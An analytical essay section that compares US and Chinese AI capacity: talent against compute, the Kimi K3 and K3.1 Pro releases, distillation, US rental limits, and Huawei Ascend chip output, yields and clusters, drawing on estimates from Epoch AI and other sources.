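The AI Futures Project gave three replies to readers who thought it had ignored Chinese talent. One was that ideas leak between companies and countries, so neither side can keep a large lead in methods. Leaks help Chinese developers keep up, but they also let American companies take an efficient Chinese method and run it on more chips. DeepSeek makes that easy by publishing its methods in detail. If both sides adopt the same improvement, everyone's chips become more productive and the ratio of American to Chinese computing power stays the same.

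The authors also thought the United States was probably ahead in methods. R1 was impressive for its price, but in the comparisons they looked at, Western models of about the same date seemed to offer more for the money. This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek had overtaken American developers in efficiency, though it is weak evidence about whether Chinese developers could do so later.

Their remaining reply was that researchers need compute to test ideas, so extra talent is worth less than it seems. China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. But America recruits from the whole world, and the authors were unsure which country had more talent overall. For the sake of argument, they assumed China had two to four times as much. In their takeoff forecast, they had estimated that a talent pool 1,000 times larger, made up of AI workers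 as productive as the best human researchers, would make progress only 25 times as fast. They wrote that on this scale China's advantage "barely even registers".

The numbers do not support such a dismissive conclusion. As an illustration, suppose that research speed always rises as the same power of talent:

25 = 1,000^a, so a = ln 25 ÷ ln 1,000 ≈ 0.47

Twice the talent then makes research about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.47), and four times the talent makes it about 1.9 times as fast. A country that did research nearly twice as fast as its rival would have a considerable advantage.

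Whether this would be enough depends on the size of the compute gap. The illustration can include compute if research speed is assumed to equal talent^0.47 × compute^0.53, so that doubling both inputs doubles the speed. The table shows the resulting Chinese research speed as a share of the American speed.

| American compute advantage | China has twice the talent | China has four times the talent | Talent China needs for equal speed |
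|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 95% | 132% | 2.2 times |
| 5 to 1 | 58% | 81% | 6.3 times |
| 16 to 1 | 31% | 43% | 24 times |

The top row is close to *AI 2027*, in which the leading American company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the pooled Chinese project. Four times the talent would put that project ahead. The reply is much stronger for the current compute gap, without pooling, because no plausible advantage in talent makes up for a ratio of 16 to 1.

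The takeoff model estimates a separate speed-up for each stage of AI capability, such as about 5 times for AI that matches the best human programmers and 25 times for AI that matches the best researchers, rather than using a single formula like this one. If the shortage of compute becomes more severe as talent grows, the first doubling of talent is worth more than the illustration suggests, and the last is worth less. On the other hand, the imaginary workers are all as good as the world's best, whereas having more university graduates mostly means having more ordinary researchers. DeepSeek hardly needs a large population to recruit from, since its founder wants about 300 people, according to Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk.

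The AI Futures Project also cited OpenAI's budget, in which compute cost six times as much as labour. In the illustration, an efficient company would divide its budget between talent and compute in proportion to their exponents. OpenAI's budget therefore implies an exponent of one seventh for talent, so two to four times the talent would speed up research by only 10% to 22%. But it also implies that 1,000 times the talent would make research less than three times as fast, which contradicts the project's own figure of 25. This is probably because much of OpenAI's compute serves customers, which makes its total budget a poor guide to how much talent is worth in research.

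### What Chinese developers say

Some of China's leading researchers are less optimistic than the foreign analysts who cite their work. In January 2026, several spoke at Tsinghua University's AGI-Next summit in Beijing. Speakers including Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). One speaker thought even that might be "highly optimistic".

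Lin said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. This is far more than the fivefold national gap, but Lin was comparing companies. He added that his own side used the vast majority of its compute to meet daily demand, while OpenAI and others could put enormous resources into the next generation of research.

Lin's second point helps explain how a moderate gap in total compute becomes a much larger one in research. Suppose one country has 100 units of compute and uses 50% to serve users, while another has 20 units and uses 80%. The first has 50 units left for research and the second has 4, so a ratio of 5 to 1 has become 12.5 to 1. An efficient model reduces the problem, since each answer needs fewer chips, but it may also attract more users.

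Tang Jie of Zhipu warned at the summit that the gap might be widening, because American companies keep their strongest models to themselves while Chinese companies publish theirs. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic than most. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, as had happened with electric cars. But he too wanted progress in chipmaking, and he thought his colleagues were better at getting the most out of a few GPUs than at inventing the next paradigm.

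Company scientists have reasons to emphasise their handicaps. Doing so lowers expectations and may persuade Beijing to let them import more chips. But their companies also needed investors, who would presumably rather hear that they were close to winning. The scientists' evidence is strongest on things they deal with every day, such as how much compute they have left after serving users. The forecast of a less than 20% chance was about overtaking, so a Chinese model that comes close does not contradict it.

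### Having a good model and being able to run it

Some China specialists accept that Chinese models may match American ones but still think compute will decide the contest. Schneider, who studied in Beijing and lived in China for three years, made this case in late July 2026 in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. He expected methods and data to even out between the countries because companies can copy methods, steal weights and pay people to label data, but they can't copy chips. A country's gains from AI would therefore depend on how much of it people there can use.

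Lennart Heim, who analyses compute at the RAND Corporation and is not a China specialist, had made much the same argument in 2025. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he wrote that a factory with fewer production lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't sell as many. He also compared AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many of them, in fields from drug discovery to AI research itself. Heim's prediction that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025 was premature, but his argument does not depend on the date.

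Schneider estimated that the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times as much computing power as China, including what Chinese companies rent. He expected the gap to last for five years, because analysts can count the factories and machines that will make the chips. ChinaTalk's own count puts the ratio at about 6 to 1 with rented chips and 10 to 1 without them. Schneider's figure therefore looks too high for what Chinese companies could use in July, though it may become more accurate as Washington restricts rentals.

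His position differs from *AI 2027*'s. He was thinking about the next ten years or so, and a country that can run AI on a large scale has an advantage even without an intelligence explosion. But that advantage would help little against a rival that reached superintelligence first with a few well-supplied laboratories. It also might not stop Chinese developers from winning customers abroad. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted the podcast, pointed out that a foreign company can download a Chinese model and run it on an American cloud, in which case China's chip shortage does not matter.

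Hacking is a harder case for Schneider's argument. He thought that even if China's best model equalled America's, China's security services would have far fewer chips to run it on, and so less power to attack. This is true of attacks that need a lot of computing. But Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open model from Zhipu, could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The model worked from security patches that had not yet reached users. An attacker who needs only a few successes can do serious damage without a large data centre, though a country still needs the chips to use AI throughout its economy.

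### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot gave both sides new evidence on 16 July 2026, when it announced Kimi K3. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) notes that K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 and Claude Fable 5 in 12.

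K3 was also cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 at $0.94 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than K3 at $1.04, so a buyer could get most of the saving without using a Chinese model. These prices also include any profit each company makes, so they show only indirectly how many chips it uses.

Other results were less impressive. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned at the launch that early tests could overstate how reliably K3 would do real work. A week later, American and British government testers reported on its hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests measured how often each model could turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack.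 K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A single index can therefore hide large differences, especially in skills that developers seldom advertise.

K3 was also slow, taking an average of 56 minutes on long office tasks, about two and a half times as long as Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis attributed this partly to slow service from Moonshot's own computers and partly to K3 producing more tokens per task (120,000, compared with 42,000 for its predecessor) and taking many more steps. Part of K3's improvement thus came from using more compute per task, which is awkward for a company short of chips.

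On Sunday 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers, saying demand over the previous 48 hours had "pushed close to the limits" of what it could serve (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing customers kept their access, and the company promised to admit new ones in batches as it added chips.

We would expect this if Schneider is right, but one company's difficulties are modest evidence for a national shortage. A start-up in any country might run short of capacity in the first days of a very popular product. The suspension is stronger evidence when combined with Lin's account of Alibaba, a much larger company that also spent most of its compute on serving users.

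### How much depends on copying

When a Chinese developer distills Claude by training its own model on Claude's answers, it benefits indirectly from the American compute that Anthropic used to train Claude. The developer's success therefore shows less about how far talent can replace compute.

American companies have published some evidence of large-scale distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies compete with Moonshot and want Washington to act against distillation, but only they can see what their users ask.

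Twenty-three million exchanges would help more with the later stage of training than with the initial one. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 23 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3's initial training. That is too little to have supplied most of K3's knowledge. But developers need much less data for post-training, when they train a model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. For that stage, 23 billion tokens from a stronger model would be a large amount.

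Moonshot replied that K3's improvement came from its own new designs. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator 佘 (2026) lists several, including a new method for adjusting the weights during training and a more efficient way to process long texts. 佘 also argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, is a counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot had produced a better model even though the American companies had strengthened their defences by then.

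This is a reasonable point, but it proves less than 佘 suggests. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3. Moonshot therefore did not have to train a new model from scratch. It could also have used answers collected before the defences improved. In November, Reuters reported that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said the new safeguards had slowed the company's work.

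Distillation and original research can both be important, and Chinese companies are not the only ones to distil. As Mallaby said on the podcast with Schneider, "everybody distills everybody". The distinction between distillation and original research matters most for predicting what would happen if American companies slowed down or kept their best models private. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. Two models that are equally good today could have very different prospects if one depends more on what comes from the United States.

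K3 may have depended heavily on American hardware. The technology publication The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China had been decisive in developing it, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). If that is correct, K3 is not a good example of talent replacing chips, because its talented engineers still relied on renting chips they were not allowed to buy.

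### The November rule and the late models

The American rule that caps unlicensed rentals abroad at about 750 H100s' worth of compute took effect on 19 November 2026, and will test how much Chinese developers need chips rented abroad. DeepSeek's final run for V3 would take about five months on 750 H100s. K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters for each token, nearly three times as many as V3. If Moonshot trained a model of that size as efficiently as DeepSeek trained V3, on twice as much text, it would need about 16 million chip-hours, or more than two years on 750 H100s and about two months on 10,000. By this rough estimate, the limit rules out training a new flagship at a single unlicensed site, but still allows training a model like V3.

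A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported on delays at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Moonshot, in a story carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Some of what Reuters reported had already happened, and some was what unnamed people expected. They gave two causes, the safeguards against distillation and the shortage of compute.

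| Development | Has it happened? | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot stopped taking new K3 subscribers | Yes, in July, as the company announced | Too little compute |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was not out by 26 November, although the company had planned to release it that month | Yes, according to two unnamed people | Partly the safeguards against distillation |
| Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic |
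| GLM-5.5 slips to the first quarter of 2027 or later | One unnamed person thinks it could | The November rule |
| Moonshot takes 12 months or more between major models, instead of six | Unnamed people expect it if the company loses all foreign compute | The November rule |

The report doesn't show that the rule has delayed any model yet. It had been in force for only a week, and Z.ai's source partly blamed distillation safeguards for GLM-5.5's delay. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year. Any delay beyond that might reflect the rule, the safeguards or ordinary trouble with a model of about 3 trillion parameters, four times the size of Z.ai's last one.

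The two companies may also react differently. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. Moonshot is more exposed because it trains its models on compute rented abroad. It has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. European data centres might not help, because the rule covers American chips anywhere outside the United States, but Moonshot might more easily find a supplier there with spare chips or a licence.

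Z.ai has meanwhile tried to save compute through better design. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says the model's new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the critics will have a good example of a chip shortage driving innovation. But GLM-5.4 was also a stopgap, which Z.ai released while it struggled to finish the much larger model it wanted.

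Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, should be a clearer test. At the company's usual pace, it would appear around January 2027. If Moonshot loses its foreign compute and still releases K4 on time, with a clear improvement over K3.1 Pro, talent and efficiency will have replaced a lot of chips. A long delay would support the compute argument, but only if Moonshot had managed to distil other models in the meantime.

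### The lag in late 2026

The most recent measurements put the best Chinese model about three to four months behind American ones of similar ability. They do not all measure the same thing:

| Measurement | Date | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: general ability, average since 2023 | Before K3 | 7 months, with a range from 4 to 14 |
| Schneider: his own estimate | July 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
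| AISI: hacking ability of K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | About 4 months |
| EconoTimes: K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | December 2026 | 93 days |

The hacking result comes from *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, in three simulated computer networks, though neither model could complete the hardest one. In July the institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and it thought its July estimate still broadly held. Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind closed ones in general ability in the first part of 2026. Not all open models are Chinese, so these gaps only roughly indicate China's position.

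EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the shortest lag, reporting that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with an American model. It also puts K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Intelligence Index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) shows a gap of three points six weeks earlier, at the model's launch on 23 October, when it scored 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 58.

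Part of this apparent fall must be due to a change of scale, because K3.1 Pro's score dropped to 46 or 47 without any change in the model. But there was also a real change, because American companies released stronger models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's general index. The lag tends to shrink when a Chinese company releases a flagship and grow again when American companies respond, so a measurement from a single week can mislead.

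Measuring the gap in months is also backward-looking, because it compares a new Chinese model with the American model it has just caught, not the best one available. The current American lead will be known only when a Chinese model matches today's best American model. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. If Moonshot's K4 were the first Chinese model to equal it, and arrived in mid-2027 as its sources fear, the lag would be at least seven months, roughly the average since 2023. If K4 arrived on time in January and equalled it, the lag would be about two months, the shortest yet.

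## Huawei's Ascend chips and the prospect of Chinese self-sufficiency

If Washington keeps Chinese developers from renting American chips abroad, they will need many more chips from Chinese factories. The scenarios mostly assume that those factories will matter little before the 2030s. Some analysts of Chinese industry think that this underrates the factories and that American controls are a main reason the factories are improving.

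Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* made this argument in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. It examined five "loaded assumptions" behind American AI policy, beginning with the belief that controls would throttle Chinese chipmaking. Rhodium thought China could increase its output of 7-nanometre chips and reduce defects for as long as SMIC's machines kept running. Paul Triolo, who advises companies at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, discussed the question in mid-2026 in AI Proem's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*. He agreed that the controls had slowed China's production of advanced AI chips, but said they had accelerated important parts of the industry.

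### How controls can help Chinese chipmakers

Before the controls, Chinese AI developers had little reason to buy from Huawei. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market, its chips were better, and developers' software already ran on them. When Washington restricted those chips, Huawei gained customers it could not have won by competing. These customers bring revenue, and their engineers find faults that Huawei can fix. Triolo considers DeepSeek especially useful to Huawei because DeepSeek's programmers can write code directly for the hardware.

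Something similar happened with chipmaking machines. In October 2022 American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese factories. According to Triolo, Japanese and Chinese competitors then got access to the equipment there and learned from it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a later Rhodium study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found that since mid-2024 the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China had fallen by about 3% a year, while those of the five leading Chinese toolmakers had grown by 36% a year. Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the market. If the whole market followed those two rates, Chinese toolmakers would overtake them in a little over three years, though probably not in lithography, where China is weakest.

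State money keeps China's chip factories going. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, estimate that less than 50% of the chips made on SMIC's 7-nanometre lines work, compared with about 90% at TSMC. A private company would struggle to make a profit on such a line, but Beijing's latest national chip fund has $47.5 billion. Goujon and colleagues describe China's protected home market and huge production capacity as a "twin structural advantage".

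US export controls only partly explain Beijing's support for Huawei, which it would probably have favoured anyway. China's 2017 AI plan identified hardware as a weakness five years before Washington restricted AI chips, and Beijing now limits imports of Nvidia's H200 even though Washington allows some sales.

The argument that export controls backfire is much stronger for chips than for chipmaking tools. A ban on finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but a ban on tools makes it harder for them to supply those customers. One participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum discussion, thought that controls on chips but not tools could push China into making competitive chips of its own. Triolo recalls that SMIC had ordered an EUV machine before the Dutch government, under American pressure, withdrew the licence. SMIC would almost certainly be further ahead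 today if it had received that machine.

### Lithography, yield, memory and software

An AI chip does its arithmetic on one or more pieces of silicon called logic dies. SMIC prints Huawei's dies with deep ultraviolet machines, whose light has a longer wavelength than EUV. To draw lines finer than these machines can print in one exposure, SMIC splits a layer's pattern into several parts and exposes each separately, a technique called multi-patterning. TSMC and Samsung both made 7-nanometre chips this way before they switched to EUV, so the method works. But each extra exposure takes time and adds another chance of error.

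SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million, and Epoch AI expects this twofold advantage to last through 2030.

SMIC also has much less capacity than TSMC, whose lines for chips finer than 7 nanometres can process more than 11 times as many wafers as the 7-nanometre lines of SMIC and Huawei. In mid-2026 Triolo thought SMIC might double its advanced capacity within six months, but he also said companies were competing for it. Huawei used to get most of it, partly because the government had probably told SMIC to give Huawei priority, but chip start-ups and internet companies such as Alibaba now want it too. On a visit to China, Triolo heard that one start-up had lost some of its promised wafers because a larger company offered more money.

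Yield is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die, the share of dies that work is roughly e^(−D × A). Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 1.37 square centimetres with a yield of 70%:

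D = −ln 0.70 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26

At the same defect rate, only about 12% of dies measuring 8 square centimetres would work.

This helps explain why Huawei made its newest AI chip smaller. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, has two of about 4 square centimetres, which is 40% less silicon per chip. With 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. Real yields may differ, but these figures are not far from a Financial Times report in early 2025 that SMIC had raised its yield on Ascend chips from 20% to 40%.

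Memory is currently the tightest limit on Ascend production. Goujon and colleagues calculate that SMIC could supply enough logic dies in 2027 for about 1.2 million Ascend chips under pessimistic assumptions, or for more than 6 million if yields reached 50% and Ascend chips received half of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity. Each chip would also need high-bandwidth memory, which China has only begun to make.

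Huawei has relied on foreign high-bandwidth memory for its Ascend chips. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before an American ban took effect. They had plenty of warning. According to Rhodium Group, the press reported the planned ban six months before Washington acted. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026 and then depend on smuggling and Chinese suppliers, mainly ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT).

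Huawei also got around the export controls on logic dies. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, and a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore poor evidence of what China can make on its own.

Huawei's software further reduces what customers get out of the chips. Developers program Nvidia's chips through a system called CUDA, which Nvidia has improved for almost two decades. Blablová and Rahman reported that developers often found Huawei's equivalent, CANN, unstable and badly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

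Since then, Chinese chips have evidently proved able to handle a very large training run. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, considers this plausible. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 10^25 operations. Cunningham thinks the chips could have done this in about 33 days. He infers from Meituan's description of the chips' memory that they were the older Ascend 910B or something similar. LongCat is still clearly weaker than the leading models.

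### Linking hundreds or thousands of chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia puts 72 chips in a group with very fast links, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical cables to join 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks. The CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips but does only about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as 72 Nvidia B200s.

CloudMatrix also needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's system to supply the same computing power. That matters less in China than it would elsewhere. Goujon and colleagues think China will have enough electricity to match America's total compute in 2030 even with such inefficient hardware.

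Huawei's need for more parts is a harder problem, because it is short of working dies and memory. In a footnote to its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project noted that Huawei needs about twice as much silicon and twice as much memory as Nvidia for the same performance. Better connections between chips let Huawei get more out of its existing supply but don't increase that supply.

Huawei has announced its next, far larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD (Gordon, 2025, *Huawei reveals plans for new Ascend AI chips and superclusters*). It is due at the end of 2026 and will connect 8,192 chips in 128 racks covering 1,000 square metres, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* and Epoch AI. About 17 racks of Nvidia's B300s would offer the same peak speed for 4-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use to run models.

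In CloudMatrix, any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei cannot manage this with 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in layers. Sixty-four chips share a rack, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and eight groups form the whole system. Data moving between groups travels over shared links, which may be congested. Each chip can send a terabyte per second into the network, but a distant chip may not receive it at that speed.

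The software therefore has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. The system may suit models like DeepSeek's, which consist of many specialised parts called experts and send each token to only a few. With more chips, each needs to hold fewer experts, and the messages between chips are small. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this one works.

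Linking Ascend chips together helps more with answering users than with training a leading model. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of three to five Ascend chips in answering users, and of eight to ten in training. Training needs more arithmetic, and it keeps the whole cluster exchanging data, so one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

### A twenty-fifth of Nvidia's compute

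Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. It worked out Huawei's total from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column below shows the number of chips of each type multiplied by Epoch AI's rating for that type.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
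| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 325,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 865,000 |

The total is close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's chips come to 23 million H100e, about 26 times as much. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as powerful (3.9 H100e compared with 0.59). The estimate is uncertain, but even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei, it would produce only 6% as much compute as Nvidia.

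More than 40% of Huawei's compute in the table depends on foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory and did not make the 950PR, it would produce about 120,000 H100e, while Nvidia's total is nearly 200 times as large.

Epoch AI counts the 910C as 0.76 of an H100 but the newer 950 as only about 0.51. The two ratings are based on different number formats. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, and the H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers or 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. The 950 supports the 8-bit format that Epoch AI normally uses, so Epoch AI divided its 1,000 trillion operations a second by 1,979 trillion. The 910C does not support that format, so Epoch AI divided its 16-bit speed of about 752 trillion by 989 trillion. The 950 also has less silicon than the 910C, and Cunningham thinks the 910C may still be slightly faster at 16-bit work.

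The number format also affects the comparison with Nvidia. Somala and Bye's estimate that a 950 has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300 is for 4-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 is worth about 2.5 H100e and the 950 about a fifth of that. Memory speed often matters more for inference, and the 950DT has half the B300's. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

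Huawei is far behind Nvidia, but by these figures the Council on Foreign Relations overstated the gap. It argued that even if Huawei's output increased a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. A hundred times 880,000 H100e is 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia will produce in 2026.

### Horinger and DeepSeek's planned site

Cottier and Bye estimate that the buildings now operating at Huawei's Horinger campus hold about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could support, then used Huawei's past sales to work out which chips probably filled them. The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, because nobody outside can see the chips themselves.

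Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, and Huawei will not make enough chips in 2026 to fill Colossus 2. Horinger is also weaker evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency than its size suggests, because many of its Ascend 910C chips probably contain TSMC dies and Korean memory.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a building full of 950DTs should open. That building adds 135 megawatts of power but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 per megawatt, compared with about 480 for the older buildings. However, Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses only a third as much energy as a 910C to produce a token, so an H100e of the newer chips is not equivalent to an H100e of the older ones. The campus may therefore improve more than the H100e total suggests.

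DeepSeek reportedly has a similar project. In September 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) described plans for at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre DeepSeek is building. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) traces the story to Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources, so the plan is unconfirmed. The sources expected DeepSeek to use the site mainly to run models for its users.

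At Epoch AI's rating, 160,000 chips would provide about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger today, and would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) reports that the timing depends on Huawei's production capacity, and CBINEWS reports that delivery could take more than a year. DeepSeek has said that a shortage of compute limits how many requests its best model can handle, and that the model's price should fall sharply once Huawei's new systems arrive in quantity.

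### A large share of China and a small share of the world

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" in chips. He had a motive to say so, because he wanted permission to sell there, but someone who looked only at the Chinese market could honestly have reached the same view. In May 2025, Huang put Nvidia's share of that market at 50%, down from about 90% before the export controls, and Huawei was the main Chinese supplier.

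Huawei's share of the Chinese market can rise even if it doesn't make more chips. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei's share of that combined total was about 17%. If Washington had blocked all of Nvidia's deliveries that year, Huawei's share would have been 100%, but China would have had about a million fewer chips.

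Huawei has grown quickly, from 200,000 chips in 2024 to an estimated 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. ChinaTalk counted Chinese-made chips equivalent to about 900,000 H100s, half of the compute inside China. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80% of the compute that Chinese chipmakers produce. That would give Huawei the equivalent of about 720,000 H100s, or 40% of the compute in China but less than 4% of the world's.

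A critic who says Huawei is replacing Nvidia and a scenario author who says Huawei hardly matters can therefore both be right. The world share is more relevant to an AGI race, because Chinese developers have to compete with American ones. The Chinese share is a better guide to how much damage a complete cut-off would do. A country that makes half of its own compute can keep running most of its AI services without Nvidia, although its best models might suffer.

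### Too late for 2027

The AI Futures Project told readers who thought *AI 2027* had overlooked Chinese chipmaking that China could not make its own compute "quickly enough to matter by 2027". It expected SMIC's chips to still be expensive and behind the frontier in 2027 and 2028, when it thought an intelligence explosion would be under way. It also expected Beijing to still be relying partly on smuggled chips and wafers.

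The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the Western scenarios' assumption of a compute gap. Even in Rhodium's best case for 2027, Huawei's 6 million Ascend 950s would provide the computing power of about 3 million H100s, or 13% of what Nvidia will produce in 2026. Huawei would probably not have enough memory to finish that many chips.

But China could train a few strong models without matching Nvidia's output. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the initial training of a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 days if the cluster ran unusually well or badly. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in five days. He thinks 50,000 to 100,000 of the Huawei chips could be enough for the whole project, including experiments and later training, if one laboratory had them for most of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000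 of them in 2026.

China could therefore probably stay fairly close to the frontier on its own chips if the frontier stopped advancing, but it would have trouble if progress sped up, because AI systems doing research day and night need chips for every copy and every experiment. *AI 2027* predicts this acceleration, so its reply is stronger if its forecast of AI progress is right.

In the *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* discussion, one author conceded that China might have mastered EUV by the 2030s, which would make the compute gap temporary. A policy that gains two years is much more valuable if those years are the decisive ones.

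### Epoch AI's four-year lag

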